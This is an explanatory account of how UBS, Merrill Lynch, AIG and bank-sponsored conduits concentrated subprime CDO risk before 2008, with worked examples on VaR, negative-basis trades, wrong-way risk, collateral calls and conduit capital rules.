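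UBS chose the size of the cover by analysing past price movements, and the analysis indicated that 2% to 4% would absorb any loss. A calculation with invented numbers shows how somebody could reach such a figure. Suppose that a tranche's price has moved with a daily standard deviation of 0.05% and that daily changes are independent. Over a year of 252 trading days the standard deviation is

0.05% × √252 ≈ 0.8%.

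Multiplying this by 2.33, as in a 99% VaR, gives a loss of about 1.85%. If the daily standard deviation is 0.1%, the result is about 3.7%. Cover of 2% to 4% would then exceed the loss in roughly 99 years out of 100, provided that prices kept behaving as they had before. With the smaller standard deviation, a 30% fall in a year would be about 38 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution.

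The hedge was about as large as the loss that past prices suggested, so it depended on the same kind of evidence as the VaR figure. If past prices understated the tranche's risk, they also understated the protection it needed, so the hedge could not compensate for the VaR model's mistake.

Salmon also quotes UBS's losses up to the end of 2007. Super-senior tranches accounted for about half of the $18.7 billion total, or roughly $9.4 billion. About 63% of that, some $5.9 billion, came from positions in the AMPS group, which the desk had regarded as fully hedged. The remaining $3.5 billion or so came from the insured and unhedged tranches together. By the time of the shareholder report, losses had used up much of the AMPS protection.

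### What the net reports left out

UBS left hedged positions out of its reports to senior managers, so buying $20 million of protection could remove a $1 billion position from those reports. An accurate net figure would have subtracted only the $20 million the hedge could pay, leaving $980 million in the report. UBS's mistake was to record only whether a position was hedged, not how much of the loss the hedge covered.

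Senior managers had no overview of subprime positions across the bank either. The CDO desk, DRCM and the unit that managed the bank's cash all held such positions, and each unit's holdings could look manageable by themselves. UBS's risk systems also held too little information about the mortgages behind the securities, such as the year lenders had made them, although loans from 2006 were already performing badly. Even a suspicious manager would have struggled to work out from these systems how much the bank might lose.

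The group's executives relied on stress tests more than on any other risk tool, but these too used optimistic assumptions about AAA securities. According to the Commission, an error in assessing a single product passed through every later stage of the process because nobody further up checked it. The VaR figures, stress tests and risk reports could therefore all be consistent, which probably made senior managers overconfident.

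### Approval one deal at a time

UBS required special approval for unusual transactions under a procedure called Transaction Requiring Prior Approval, and the desk took CDOs and AMPS hedges through it one at a time. The Commission thought that the volume of AMPS trades called for the New Business Initiative, the bank's procedure for new lines of business. Such a review might have led to a ceiling on the nominal amount. UBS was preparing such a ceiling in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

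The choice of procedure matters because someone who reviews trades one at a time doesn't see the total position. A hedge on $1 billion of AAA securities can seem as reasonable the fiftieth time as the first, even though the bank by then holds $50 billion. The bank can take the total into account when reviewing the next trade only if it tracks that total and sets a limit on it, and most of the business lines had no limit on nominal amounts.

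The desk also applied for approval of an AMPS hedge only after it had bought or retained the tranche, so the Commission thought that approval of the tranche itself may have been a "fait accompli". Refusing the hedge would have left the tranche on the bank's books unhedged, which would have looked worse in every risk report. A controller who doubted the whole strategy would therefore have found it hard to refuse any particular hedge.

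UBS's internal auditors had repeatedly criticized how the bank handled both approval procedures and had warned about weak computer systems in the investment bank. But in their many reviews before the crisis, they never warned about the subprime securities themselves. The Commission adds that traders, who found the controls tedious and obstructive, pressed control staff daily for quick decisions. UBS also admitted in its shareholder report that market risk control had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its holdings grew, according to Lanka Business Online.

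### The limit UBS rejected

A limit on the size of the balance sheet would have applied to the tranches however safe they looked. Since the 1998 merger that created it, UBS had not treated the size of its balance sheet as a relevant measure of its appetite for risk. Senior managers were already discussing the balance sheet's rapid growth in 2005, and they considered limits. But the group's executives preferred to shrink the balance sheet by other means, and in January 2007 they set up a committee on assets and liabilities to work on this. The investment bank wanted to give that committee's proposals priority.

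In March 2007 a group-level risk committee rejected, for the time being, a request for hard balance sheet limits. It asked the group treasurer to keep working on internal funding charges that would better reflect the assets each business held. UBS introduced the new charges in the second and third quarters of 2007, and hard limits in the middle of the year. By then it already held most or all of its super-senior tranches.

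A balance sheet limit in March would have come too late to prevent most of the build-up, although it could have stopped UBS from adding more tranches in the second quarter. A limit in 2005 would have had a better chance of preventing the losses. When businesses have to compete for space on the balance sheet, a position that earns $2 million a year on $1 billion is an obvious candidate to drop. But balance sheet limits also restrict very safe assets such as government bonds, and a generous limit might still have left room for the tranches. The Commission considered the decision to do without such limits a legitimate business judgement, but criticized UBS for paying too little attention to the risks of a growing balance sheet and relying too much on its other controls.

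### A liquidity reserve of mortgage securities

UBS made a similar mistake with its liquidity reserve, which a bank holds so that it can raise cash quickly if lenders withdraw. The unit that managed the group's liquidity was also expected to make a profit, so it had reason to avoid assets that paid less than its cost of borrowing. It invested surplus cash in asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans such as mortgages, car loans, student loans and credit card debts. The portfolio stood at $29 billion in December 2006 and $30 billion in June 2007. According to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*, it consisted of AAA and AA securities, with 95% of the underlying assets in the United States.

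The traders assumed that they could sell these securities within a month at an acceptable price, and the control staff agreed, but they could not do so once the market became illiquid. UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on the reserve, or nearly 7% of the portfolio's value in June 2007. The losses on super-seniors were far more severe, and some of the securities in the reserve were unrelated to home loans. But a reserve has to be saleable when markets are in trouble, and UBS had filled its reserve with assets that were likely to become hard to sell then.

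In 2002, according to The Sunday Telegraph, risk managers from Zurich made a more cautious estimate. They examined about $25 billion of positions in two of UBS's American property businesses and judged that unwinding them would realistically take six months to a year. The liquidity unit later held different positions, but the estimate shows that people at UBS had expected a large amount of mortgage assets to take much longer than a month to sell.

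The CDO desk was even more optimistic about its super-senior tranches. It believed it could sell all $50 billion at short notice for what they were worth, or else add more hedges. But towards the end of the boom, the CDO business depended on banks like UBS keeping these tranches, and UBS itself had bought $20.8 billion of them from other banks. If UBS wanted to sell, the most likely buyers would be banks that already held too many and would probably want to sell at the same time. The managers saw the banks' willingness to hold tranches as a normal part of a successful business and did not consider what would happen if it ended.

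### Warnings before August 2007

Some competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing and consumer loans in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's fixed income managers also saw the housing market weakening, but they thought their own strategies carried little risk. In the second quarter of 2007 they were still sending optimistic reports to the group's executives and keeping more super-senior tranches. They never presented the White Paper of May 2007 to the investment bank's management committee, so the committee did not debate the paper's plan for growth. The mortgage and CDO teams also asked for higher limits in 2007, according to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

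The bank's own research analysts were publishing gloomier material. They gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and from the start of 2007 they questioned whether existing models could assess subprime securities at all. One alternative was to price the securities using market indices of subprime bonds. Risk managers could have used this work to test their assumptions, but the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them, so the work would not have directly shown that the super-senior tranches were in danger.

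A more direct warning came when a group risk committee reviewed losses at DRCM. The internal auditors pointed out that the lower tranches of a CDO can erode suddenly in a falling market, which makes an AAA rating on a CDO different from one on a government or corporate bond. The Commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The risk committee did order a study, which UBS called a "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun.

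According to the Commission, DRCM and the CDO desk had many similar strategies, but DRCM held no significant super-senior carry trades and invested more in other, riskier securities. CNN Money therefore overstated the similarity when it wrote that UBS had largely replicated DRCM's trades. Because of this difference, managers could attribute DRCM's losses to its riskier assets. UBS closed DRCM in May 2007, and bringing its staff and positions back into the investment bank took up much of senior managers' time in the months when they could still have reduced the bank's holdings.

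### What UBS lost

The published totals cover different periods and do not match exactly.

| Period | Write-downs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $18.7 billion | Losses in the shareholder report, about half of them on super-senior tranches |
| First quarter of 2008 | About $19 billion | US property exposure, as UBS announced on 1 April 2008 |
| January 2007 to June 2008 | $42.8 billion | The Commission's total, including DRCM; $21.7 billion on super-senior tranches |

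The figure for the first quarter of 2008 comes from the Risk.net article *UBS reveals $19 billion more subprime losses*, which also gives write-downs of $3.4 billion and $12 billion for the last two quarters of 2007. Those two add up to $15.4 billion, less than the $18.7 billion in the shareholder report, so the announced figures and the report's figure evidently cover different positions.

The other $21.1 billion in the Commission's total came from warehoused bonds, DRCM and other holdings of mortgage and asset-backed securities, including the liquidity reserve. DRCM accounted for about 22% of all write-downs, or roughly $9.4 billion. The super-senior tranches were the largest source of loss, and more than half of their write-downs came in the first half of 2008.

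By June 2008 UBS had written down the super-seniors by about 43% of their face value. Part of this could have been a temporary fall in market prices, but the write-downs were probably not too pessimistic, because Cordell and colleagues' later estimates for senior AAA tranches issued in 2006 and 2007 were even higher. In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank created a fund to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's troubled assets, a limit later reduced to $39.1 billion, according to the Risk.net article *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

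### No evidence of deliberate concealment

The Commission found no evidence that managers had purposely damaged the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn higher bonuses. Nor did it find that control staff had knowingly ignored the risks. In its view, the people who built up the positions relied on UBS's risk controls and thought the bank had enough protection. The purchases support this view. The desk kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, when the subprime market was already in trouble, which would have made little sense if it had expected them to collapse.

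This evidence is limited because UBS did not design its inquiry to establish which managers were responsible, and the Commission relied on that inquiry as well as its own. The Commission's finding also does not rule out carelessness or the effect of bonuses on people who sincerely believed in what they were doing.

The Sunday Telegraph's account is harsher. It reports that the risk managers who examined the property positions in 2002 wanted to stop them from growing. An unnamed former manager told the paper that people inside UBS knew a collapse of the American property market as "the single most dangerous risk". UBS replied that its losses came from securities based on mortgages from 2006 and 2007, not from the 2002 positions. That is a fair answer for the super-senior tranches, which the CDO desk had not begun to accumulate in 2002.

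The newspaper also describes a stress test that followed the 2002 review. The test assumed that American property prices would fall by 20% to 30%, and it produced a loss of $500 million, or 2%, on $25 billion of investments. The bank's specialists could not explain why the loss was so small. UBS had therefore considered a fall in property prices about as severe as the one that later occurred, but its estimate of the loss was too low to support a case for smaller positions.

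The Commission nevertheless ruled that UBS had broken Swiss banking law's requirement of proper business conduct. The "grave omission" was that UBS had neither correctly assessed nor adequately limited the risks of its super-senior tranches and other asset-backed securities. The Commission did not regard each weakness as a violation in itself. It took no action against the directors and executives then in office, some of whom had replaced those in charge during the build-up.

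## What happened when the hedge was an insurer's promise?

UBS's AMPS hedges covered only the first few per cent of a loss. For other super-senior tranches, UBS and its competitors bought protection on the full face value, often from monoline insurers. This protection depended on the insurer's ability to pay, though it looked much safer than the AMPS hedges.

### The profit on a negative-basis trade

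In a negative-basis trade, a bank holds a bond and buys a credit default swap on it. The basis is the yearly cost of the swap minus the interest the bond pays above a benchmark rate. If the swap costs less than this extra interest, the basis is negative and the bank keeps the difference.

In 2005 Goldman Sachs created a $1.5 billion CDO called Adirondack. Its senior tranche paid 0.32 percentage points above the benchmark, according to McDonald and Paulson (2014), in *AIG in Hindsight*, a study of the insurer AIG. Suppose that a bank borrows at the benchmark rate to buy $1 billion of a similar tranche, and pays an insurer 0.12 points a year (an invented figure) to protect all of it. The bank earns

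(0.32% − 0.12%) × $1,000,000,000 = $2 million a year.

If the trade lasts seven years, the income adds up to $14 million, which is worth about $11.6 million today at a discount rate of 5%. A bank that regards this income as certain can book the whole $11.6 million as profit on the first day, although it depends on the insurer for all seven years. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission describes UBS's super-senior trades similarly, saying that the desk hedged what it took to be a minimal remaining risk and recognized the return immediately.

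### Why the pair seemed free of credit risk

When the tranche loses value, the swap should gain the same amount, so the value of the pair stays constant. But the bank must estimate how much of that gain the insurer will pay. If it expects less than the full amount, it deducts the difference from the value of the swap and records a loss. This deduction is called a credit valuation adjustment. The table shows its effect on $1 billion of tranches if the bank expects to receive only a quarter of what the insurer owes.

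| Value of the tranche | Value of the swap if the insurer pays in full | Value of the pair if the insurer pays in full | Value of the pair if the insurer pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $900 million | $100 million | $1,000 million | $925 million |
| $700 million | $300 million | $1,000 million | $775 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $1,000 million | $625 million |

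UBS's risk reports in effect assumed full payment, since they left hedged positions out altogether.

A limit on the bank's exposure to the insurer might not have stopped the trade either. McDonald and Paulson explain that a new credit default swap is normally worth nothing to either side. If the bank measures its exposure to the insurer by the swap's current value, the exposure starts at zero, and the $1 billion pair uses none of the limit at first. If the tranche then falls by 30%, the insurer owes the bank $300 million, even though there was no new trade to refuse.

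### Wrong-way risk

The insurer is most likely to fail when the tranche has lost value, because it has guaranteed many similar tranches. This is wrong-way risk. *Pretrade and risk-based clearing* (Balson and Rausser, 2016) defines it as an adverse relation between the size of the exposure to a counterparty and that counterparty's credit quality.

Its effect can be large even when the insurer looks sound. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the $1 billion tranche falls by 40% and a 2% chance that the insurer fails and pays nothing. If the two events are independent, the bank's expected loss is

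2% × 2% × $400 million = $160,000.

If they always happen together, it is

2% × $400 million = $8 million.

The second figure is fifty times the first and would use up most of the $11.6 million profit. If the probability were 3%, the expected loss would be $12 million and the trade would lose money on average. A rating that correctly put the insurer's chance of failure at 2% would be the same in both cases, so the bank could not use it to tell them apart.

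An insurer was less likely to be able to pay if its guarantees were concentrated in similar tranches. Suppose an insurer had $2 billion to pay claims and had guaranteed $40 billion of super-senior tranches. An average loss of 5% would use up the $2 billion. At 20%, the insurer would owe $8 billion and could pay only 25 cents on the dollar. Buying protection from several insurers would not solve the problem if they had all guaranteed the same kind of CDO.

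UBS relied mainly on its own ratings of the monoline insurers. It ignored wrong-way risk and made no overall assessment that would have covered concentration. The Swiss regulator found that the bank had therefore significantly underestimated the risk that the insurers would not pay. Meanwhile, UBS cited the negative-basis hedges in its internal reports as a reason to think it was well protected.

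The insurers seem to have been as confident as the banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the large CDO arrangers and guarantors, including the monoline insurers Ambac and MBIA, "had believed their own models".

### What the insurers could pay

Monolines had traditionally insured municipal bonds. They moved heavily into mortgage CDOs after AIG pulled back from that market, according to *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a review by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association. Nearly all had AAA ratings, which they generally used to avoid posting collateral (cash or securities that the buyer can keep if the insurer fails). Some contracts required collateral only after several downgrades, when the insurer would have to post so much at once that it could go bankrupt.

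ACA, a small monoline rated only A, was the first to fail. In the autumn of 2007 it announced that its losses would wipe out its equity, and early in 2008 it had to restructure. A guarantee from such a company was of doubtful use to the holder of an AAA tranche. If the tranche deserved its rating, ACA was more likely to default than the tranche was, and if the whole market had been overrated, ACA was unlikely to have the money to pay claims.

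ISDA went through the accounts of twelve large banks and estimated that they took credit valuation adjustments of about $54 billion on monolines from 2007 to 2010. Four firms accounted for about three-quarters of the total.

| Bank | Charges on monoline insurance, 2007–2010 | Share of the bank's 2006 equity |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | $13.5 billion | 34.6% |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $12.0 billion | 11.6% |
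| UBS | $7.8 billion | 19.1% |
| Citigroup | $7.5 billion | 6.2% |

Some of these charges were for insurance on assets other than mortgage CDOs, such as securities backed by commercial property. The charges also reflect what the banks expected to lose, and the banks might still have recovered some of the roughly $18 billion in adjustments that remained on their books at the end of 2010. But UBS's settlements suggest that much of the loss was real. In 2009 UBS cancelled insurance with a market value of $6.6 billion and, by ISDA's calculation, received about $2 billion. The face value of the insurance fell by about as much as its market value, from which ISDA infers that the insured assets had become almost worthless.

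ISDA argues that the banks would have lost more without the insurers, who absorbed some of the losses. That is true of the tranches the banks held. But a bank might have bought fewer tranches if it could not have recorded them as hedged, and in that case the insurance increased its losses overall.

ISDA also recommends exchanging collateral daily from the start of a contract, but concedes that this might not have prevented the losses. The banks already owned mortgage assets, and once the monolines had insured them, nobody else would take over the risk. Regulators later introduced capital charges for the risk that a counterparty weakens.

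### Merrill Lynch's gross and net positions

Merrill Lynch, then one of the largest American investment banks, lost more on monoline insurance than any other bank in ISDA's review. A chronology by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) puts its gross super-senior exposure at $32 billion in early 2007 and $55 billion by September. *Merrill* (Calculated Risk, 2008), a financial blog's notes on an earnings call, gives the bank's net exposure to US mortgage and other asset-backed CDOs as only $15.8 billion at the end of the third quarter and $4.8 billion at the end of the year. The gross and net figures may not cover exactly the same positions, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it.

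New Jersey, which had bought Merrill shares, later sued the bank. Its complaint, State of New Jersey (2009), alleges that Merrill disclosed some assets only on a net basis and so understated its exposure to more than $58 billion of high-risk CDOs. In November 2007, Erik Sirri, the head of the SEC's market regulation division, had already said that firms had suffered "a significant risk-management failure" on super-senior CDOs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC official faults financial firms*.

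The SEC staff also recorded $95.9 billion of notional protection that Merrill Lynch had bought from financial guarantors. Only $18.7 billion of the guarantors' swaps covered super-senior mortgage CDOs by mid-2008, so most of the protection apparently covered other assets, including corporate loans and commercial mortgages. Merrill still lost heavily on the CDO swaps as the insurers weakened. For the fourth quarter of 2007, it reported adjustments of $2.6 billion on guarantors' hedges of US CDOs. Calculated Risk gives $3.1 billion for all hedges with guarantors and notes that Merrill had reserved 100% of its exposure to ACA, meaning it expected ACA to pay nothing. Merrill lost another $2.9 billion on such hedges in the second quarter of 2008, according to the Risk.net article *Merrill Lynch startles market with end-of-day news on losses*.

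In a press release of 28 July 2008, Merrill Lynch (2008) reported what its protection on super-senior CDOs had been worth a month earlier. XL Capital Assurance, a monoline insurer, had agreed to end its contracts with Merrill, which was still negotiating with several other monolines.

| Protection on super-senior CDOs | Notional amount | Value if the insurers paid in full | Deduction for the insurers' weakness | Recorded value |
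|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL Capital Assurance | $3.7 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Insurers in settlement talks | $12.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Protection that Merrill kept | $2.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | $9.1 billion | $6.2 billion | $2.9 billion |

The hedges had lost more than two-thirds of their value because the insurers were unlikely to pay. Merrill still recorded its contracts with XL at $1 billion after this reduction, but XL paid only $500 million to cancel them. Merrill received 20 cents for each dollar those contracts would have been worth with a sound insurer.

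### The sale to Lone Star

On the same day, Merrill agreed to sell super-senior CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion to an affiliate of the investment firm Lone Star Funds. The price was $6.7 billion, or about 22 cents on the dollar. Merrill had already written the CDOs down to $11.1 billion, so the sale cost it another $4.4 billion. Merrill announced an $8.5 billion share issue to replace lost capital.

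Merrill said that the sale reduced its exposure by $11.1 billion, but it also lent the buyer about 75% of the price, roughly $5 billion. It could recover this loan only from the buyer's assets, which would consist solely of the CDOs. Lone Star therefore risked about $1.7 billion. If the CDOs proved to be worth less than about 16% of their face value, Merrill would bear the further loss.

The loan put Merrill back in a position like a super-senior holder's, because another investor took the first losses and Merrill took the rest. The terms were much safer than before because the price had already fallen so far, and Merrill's maximum loss had dropped from $11.1 billion to about $5 billion. Counting the CDOs as simply sold would still have left out that $5 billion.

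### AIG's side of the contract

AIG was a global insurance group with about $1 trillion of assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps that covered assets with a face value of $527 billion at the end of 2007. Swaps on CDOs backed by mortgages and other loans made up only $78 billion of this but caused almost all the losses. Most of the rest helped European banks reduce their capital requirements, and AIG lost only about 0.1% on those swaps in 2008.

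AIG had designed its CDO swaps so that its model showed no loss with 99.85% confidence, even in a scenario based on the worst recession since the Second World War. According to Balson and Rausser, its executives treated the probability of default as zero. That would make the premiums free income, which may explain why AIG did little to hedge the swaps. It decided to stop selling them around the end of 2005, although deals already under way kept the total growing until about mid-2006.

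AIG's balance sheet did not show the swaps at full size. Selling protection on $1 billion of CDOs exposes the seller to much the same risk as buying the CDOs with $1 billion of borrowed money. McDonald and Paulson found that counting AIG's swaps as if they were such purchases raised its assets by 50%, from 11 times its equity to almost 17 times. AIG's 2006 annual report gave a total for the swaps but no breakdown.

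AIG's own investments also exposed it to wrong-way risk. Its life insurance subsidiaries lent securities to banks in exchange for cash, and AIG put 65% of that cash into mortgage-backed securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs. A fall in the housing market would therefore increase the claims on its swaps and reduce the value of the assets it might sell to pay them.

AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was no more worried than the company's executives. It reviewed the swaps in July 2007 and decided that the risk was too small to measure, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral from AIG a week later.

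### Why collateral calls came before the final losses

AIG's model estimated how much it would have to pay if the CDOs it insured lost principal. But most of its contracts also required it to post collateral if the CDOs' market price fell far enough, and AIG had made no provision for that. An internal report estimated that a 1% fall in the price of the insured CDOs would cause a paper loss of $710 million. At that rate, a 30% fall would cause a paper loss of about $21 billion, even if every CDO eventually paid in full.

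Each contract had its own terms. Goldman's swaps with AIG covered $17.09 billion, and AIG owed collateral only for losses above 4% of that amount, as long as it kept its AA rating. If the CDOs fell by 20%, Goldman's loss would be $3.42 billion and AIG would have to post

(20% − 4%) × $17.09 billion = $2.73 billion.

If a downgrade then removed the 4% threshold, AIG would immediately owe another $684 million, even if the value of the CDOs did not change further. Merrill had $9.9 billion of swaps with AIG and a threshold of 8%, so it could claim an additional $792 million. Under these terms, AIG needed the most cash just when other lenders had reason to withdraw.

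Goldman first asked for $1.8 billion in collateral from AIG and settled for $450 million, according to The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss*. The two companies kept arguing about prices because the CDOs seldom traded. By September 2008 AIG had posted many billions to the buyers of its protection and had about $9 billion of cash left. Most of its other liquid assets belonged to insurance subsidiaries, whose regulators restricted transfers to the parent company. On 15 September the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the total demand for collateral rose by $8.6 billion in a day.

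AIG's collapse had other causes besides the swaps. On the same day, AIG had to return $5.2 billion to firms that had borrowed its securities, and its losses on securities lending eventually reached at least $21 billion. It was also struggling to renew its short-term debt. The Federal Reserve agreed to rescue it on 16 September.

By then AIG had lost $33.9 billion on the CDO swaps, more than 40% of the amount insured at the end of 2007. Joseph Cassano, who had run AIG Financial Products, maintained that AIG would have had "few, if any, realised losses" if it had kept the swaps, according to Insurance Times' *Ex-AIG FP boss would have got taxpayer a better deal*. McDonald and Paulson tested this by tracking the CDOs until September 2014. They found recorded write-downs of 1.3% overall and 5.6% among the CDOs that had been paid off, the only ones with data. They expected the final losses to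 be higher. So Cassano was wrong that the tranches were sound, but the losses recorded by 2014 were much smaller than the fall in price that had exhausted AIG's cash.

Balson and Rausser estimated the losses on AIG's swaps from market indices of subprime bonds and found that the buyers' collateral calls were too small and came too late. At the widest point, the calls fell more than $20 billion short of the estimated losses. The estimate is rough because the indices did not cover mortgages from before the second half of 2005, and Balson and Rausser used AIG's own valuations to extend them backwards.

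They also calculated how much extra collateral AIG would have had to post if it had been required to cover possible future losses, measured by a one-month 99% VaR based on the latest 22 trading days of index prices. AIG would have faced a demand for about $7.7 billion in February 2007, when it could still have paid and perhaps hedged some of its risk. VaR based on recent market prices would therefore have given a useful warning.

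### Who paid AIG's buyers?

AIG's customers were better protected than the monolines' customers because AIG had already posted $22.4 billion in collateral to them, about two-thirds of what it owed them. McDonald and Paulson calculate that if AIG had defaulted, none of the six banks with the largest unpaid claims would have lost more than 10% of its equity on them. But a default would also have left the banks with unhedged CDOs in a falling market, and selling them could have pushed prices down further.

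The rescue spared the banks this outcome. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a company, Maiden Lane III, that bought the insured CDOs from the banks and ended the swaps. It paid about $608 million for Adirondack securities, or 58% of their $1,055 million face value. The banks also kept the collateral that AIG had posted. According to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010), the rescue quickly made AIG's buyers "whole". AIG reported in March 2009 that $93 billion had gone to banks, including $12.9 billion to Goldman, though these totals may include payments unrelated to the swaps.

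The New York Fed eventually reported a gain of about $9.5 billion on Maiden Lane III and a second company that bought AIG's mortgage bonds, but the public had taken a risk that private lenders had refused. A group of banks had considered lending to AIG on 15 September and decided against it after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

Merrill's net figures had treated protection from XL and from AIG alike as hedges, but AIG's probably held only because the government stepped in.

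## How did off-balance-sheet conduits leave the risk with the banks?

UBS and Merrill Lynch relied on insurers' promises to pay, but with conduits, a kind of off-balance-sheet vehicle, the banks themselves guaranteed the debts. They held little or no capital against the conduits' assets, and when lenders withdrew in 2007, the banks had to repay them.

### How a conduit worked

A conduit bought assets such as mortgages, companies' unpaid invoices and AAA-rated securities, which typically had three to five years to run. It paid for them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on the assets. Money market funds bought most of this paper. It usually fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by issuing more. A conduit had no staff or offices. Its sponsor, usually a large bank, managed the investments and kept most of the income left after interest and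 expenses.

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the United States grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the total of US Treasury bills (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*).

Like a bank, a conduit borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones, but it had little or no capital to absorb losses. Money market funds could legally buy only paper with high ratings, and rating agencies gave those ratings largely because a bank backed the conduit.

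### What the sponsors promised

The strongest promise was a credit guarantee, under which the bank repaid maturing paper whatever had happened to the assets. Regulators treated this as equivalent to owning the assets, so commercial banks rarely used it.

Banks mostly gave their conduits liquidity guarantees. These required the bank to repay maturing paper only if the conduit's assets were not in default, so in principle investors bore the risk of default. But the contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or, for unrated assets, a rise in late payments above a set level. Either was likely to take longer than the few weeks until the paper fell due, so the bank would likely have to repay investors before the guarantee lapsed.

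Suppose a conduit owns $1 billion of AAA securities and has issued $1 billion of commercial paper. The securities' price falls by 15%, but they are still investment grade. The investors refuse to renew their paper, and the bank has to buy the securities for $1 billion although they are worth $850 million. The bank loses $150 million, and the investors get all their money back. If the agencies downgrade the securities to junk two months later, the investors lose nothing because they have already been repaid.

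Some guarantees lasted even longer. *ABCP how eligible is your liquidity*, an American Banker trade article from before the 2004 rule change, reported that most conduits that bought securities for profit could draw on their bank until an asset's rating fell to CCC, well below investment grade.

Two other forms of support were weaker. Some conduits issued extendible notes, whose repayment they could postpone, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before the notes came due. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) had some capital of their own. *Revenge of the Steamroller*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Arteta, Carey and colleagues, reports that notes that took the first losses made up 4% to 8% of an SIV's funding. The rest came from commercial paper and longer-term notes, and the bank's credit line covered only part of the debt. If an SIV had $60 million of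 first-loss notes for each $1 billion of assets, a 6% fall in the assets would wipe them out, and a 20% fall would leave the other lenders short by $140 million. The bank had no contractual duty to make up that shortfall.

### The capital required for $1 billion of assets

Banks had to hold capital of roughly 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The weight was 100% for an ordinary corporate loan and, in the United States, 20% for an AAA asset-backed security. For a guarantee, regulators first multiplied the amount by a conversion factor, which set how much of it to count:

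capital = amount guaranteed × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%.

Until 2004, US regulators applied a factor of zero to liquidity guarantees of a year or less. They raised it to 10% in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), with effect from 30 September that year. A short guarantee on $1 billion of AAA securities then required

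$1,000 million × 10% × 20% × 8% = $1.6 million.

| How the bank is exposed to the $1 billion | Conversion factor | Capital if the assets are corporate loans | Capital if they are AAA securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| It owns the assets | None needed | $80 million | $16 million |
| Credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million | $16 million |
| Liquidity guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $40 million | $8 million |
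| Liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the change | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Liquidity guarantee of a year or less, after the change | 10% | $8 million | $1.6 million |

A bank could give a guarantee for 364 days and renew it each year. It then had much the same exposure as under a longer guarantee but had to hold only a fifth of the capital.

The regulators recognized that a short guarantee carried credit risk, since a conduit could make its bank buy assets at the first sign of trouble. They therefore required a bank to count a guarantee in full if it covered loans 90 or more days overdue or, if the assets were rated at the outset, securities that had fallen below investment grade. This made the guarantee in the example slightly safer for the bank, but the bank would still have had to buy the securities at full price while they were investment grade.

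The regulators had originally proposed a factor of 20%. Seven commenters objected that this was too high, citing small past losses, and six of them suggested 5% to 10%. The regulators largely agreed, adding that 10% was closer to the capital that banks set aside for such guarantees. They thus based a requirement meant to restrain banks partly on the banks' own estimates, and both the requirement and the estimates relied on a record in which investors had not abandoned the whole market at once.

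### How the assets stayed off the balance sheet

The 2004 rule raised the capital requirement for short-term guarantees, yet the market soon started growing again because the rule also permanently excluded conduits' assets from banks' risk-weighted totals, so banks had to count only their guarantees. American accounting authorities had reviewed the treatment of conduits after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. In 2003 they told many sponsors to bring conduits onto their balance sheets. Without the exclusion, banks would then have needed as much capital for the conduits' assets as for their own.

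US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compared capital with total assets regardless of how risky they seemed. Regulators refused a request to exempt conduits from it. But the ratio counted only assets on the balance sheet, and a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to an outside investor. Because defaults had been rare, the expected loss was tiny. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1% of the assets. For a $1 billion conduit, an investor would take the first $1 million of losses and the bank would remain exposed to the other $999 million. This protection was much thinner than UBS's AMPS hedges but had a similar effect on the reported position. Citigroup restructured its large conduits this way, which left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

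In Europe, new accounting standards required banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, but most regulators still treated the conduits as off-balance-sheet when they calculated capital. European banks therefore did not need such a sale to avoid the capital charge. Their accounts could show the full size of the assets while their capital ratios excluded them.

### Who paid when investors left?

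On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. By December the amount of this paper outstanding in the United States had fallen to $833 billion.

Acharya and colleagues used this run to find out who had carried the risk. They collected rating reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and records of 777,758 sales of commercial paper by 349 conduits. They compared conduits by type of guarantee in the four months before and after 9 August. Paper with extendible or SIV support fell by about half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees, but they found no significant difference between liquidity and credit guarantees. Investors seem to have regarded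 liquidity and credit guarantees as equally safe, although regulators counted liquidity guarantees at 10% or less and credit guarantees in full.

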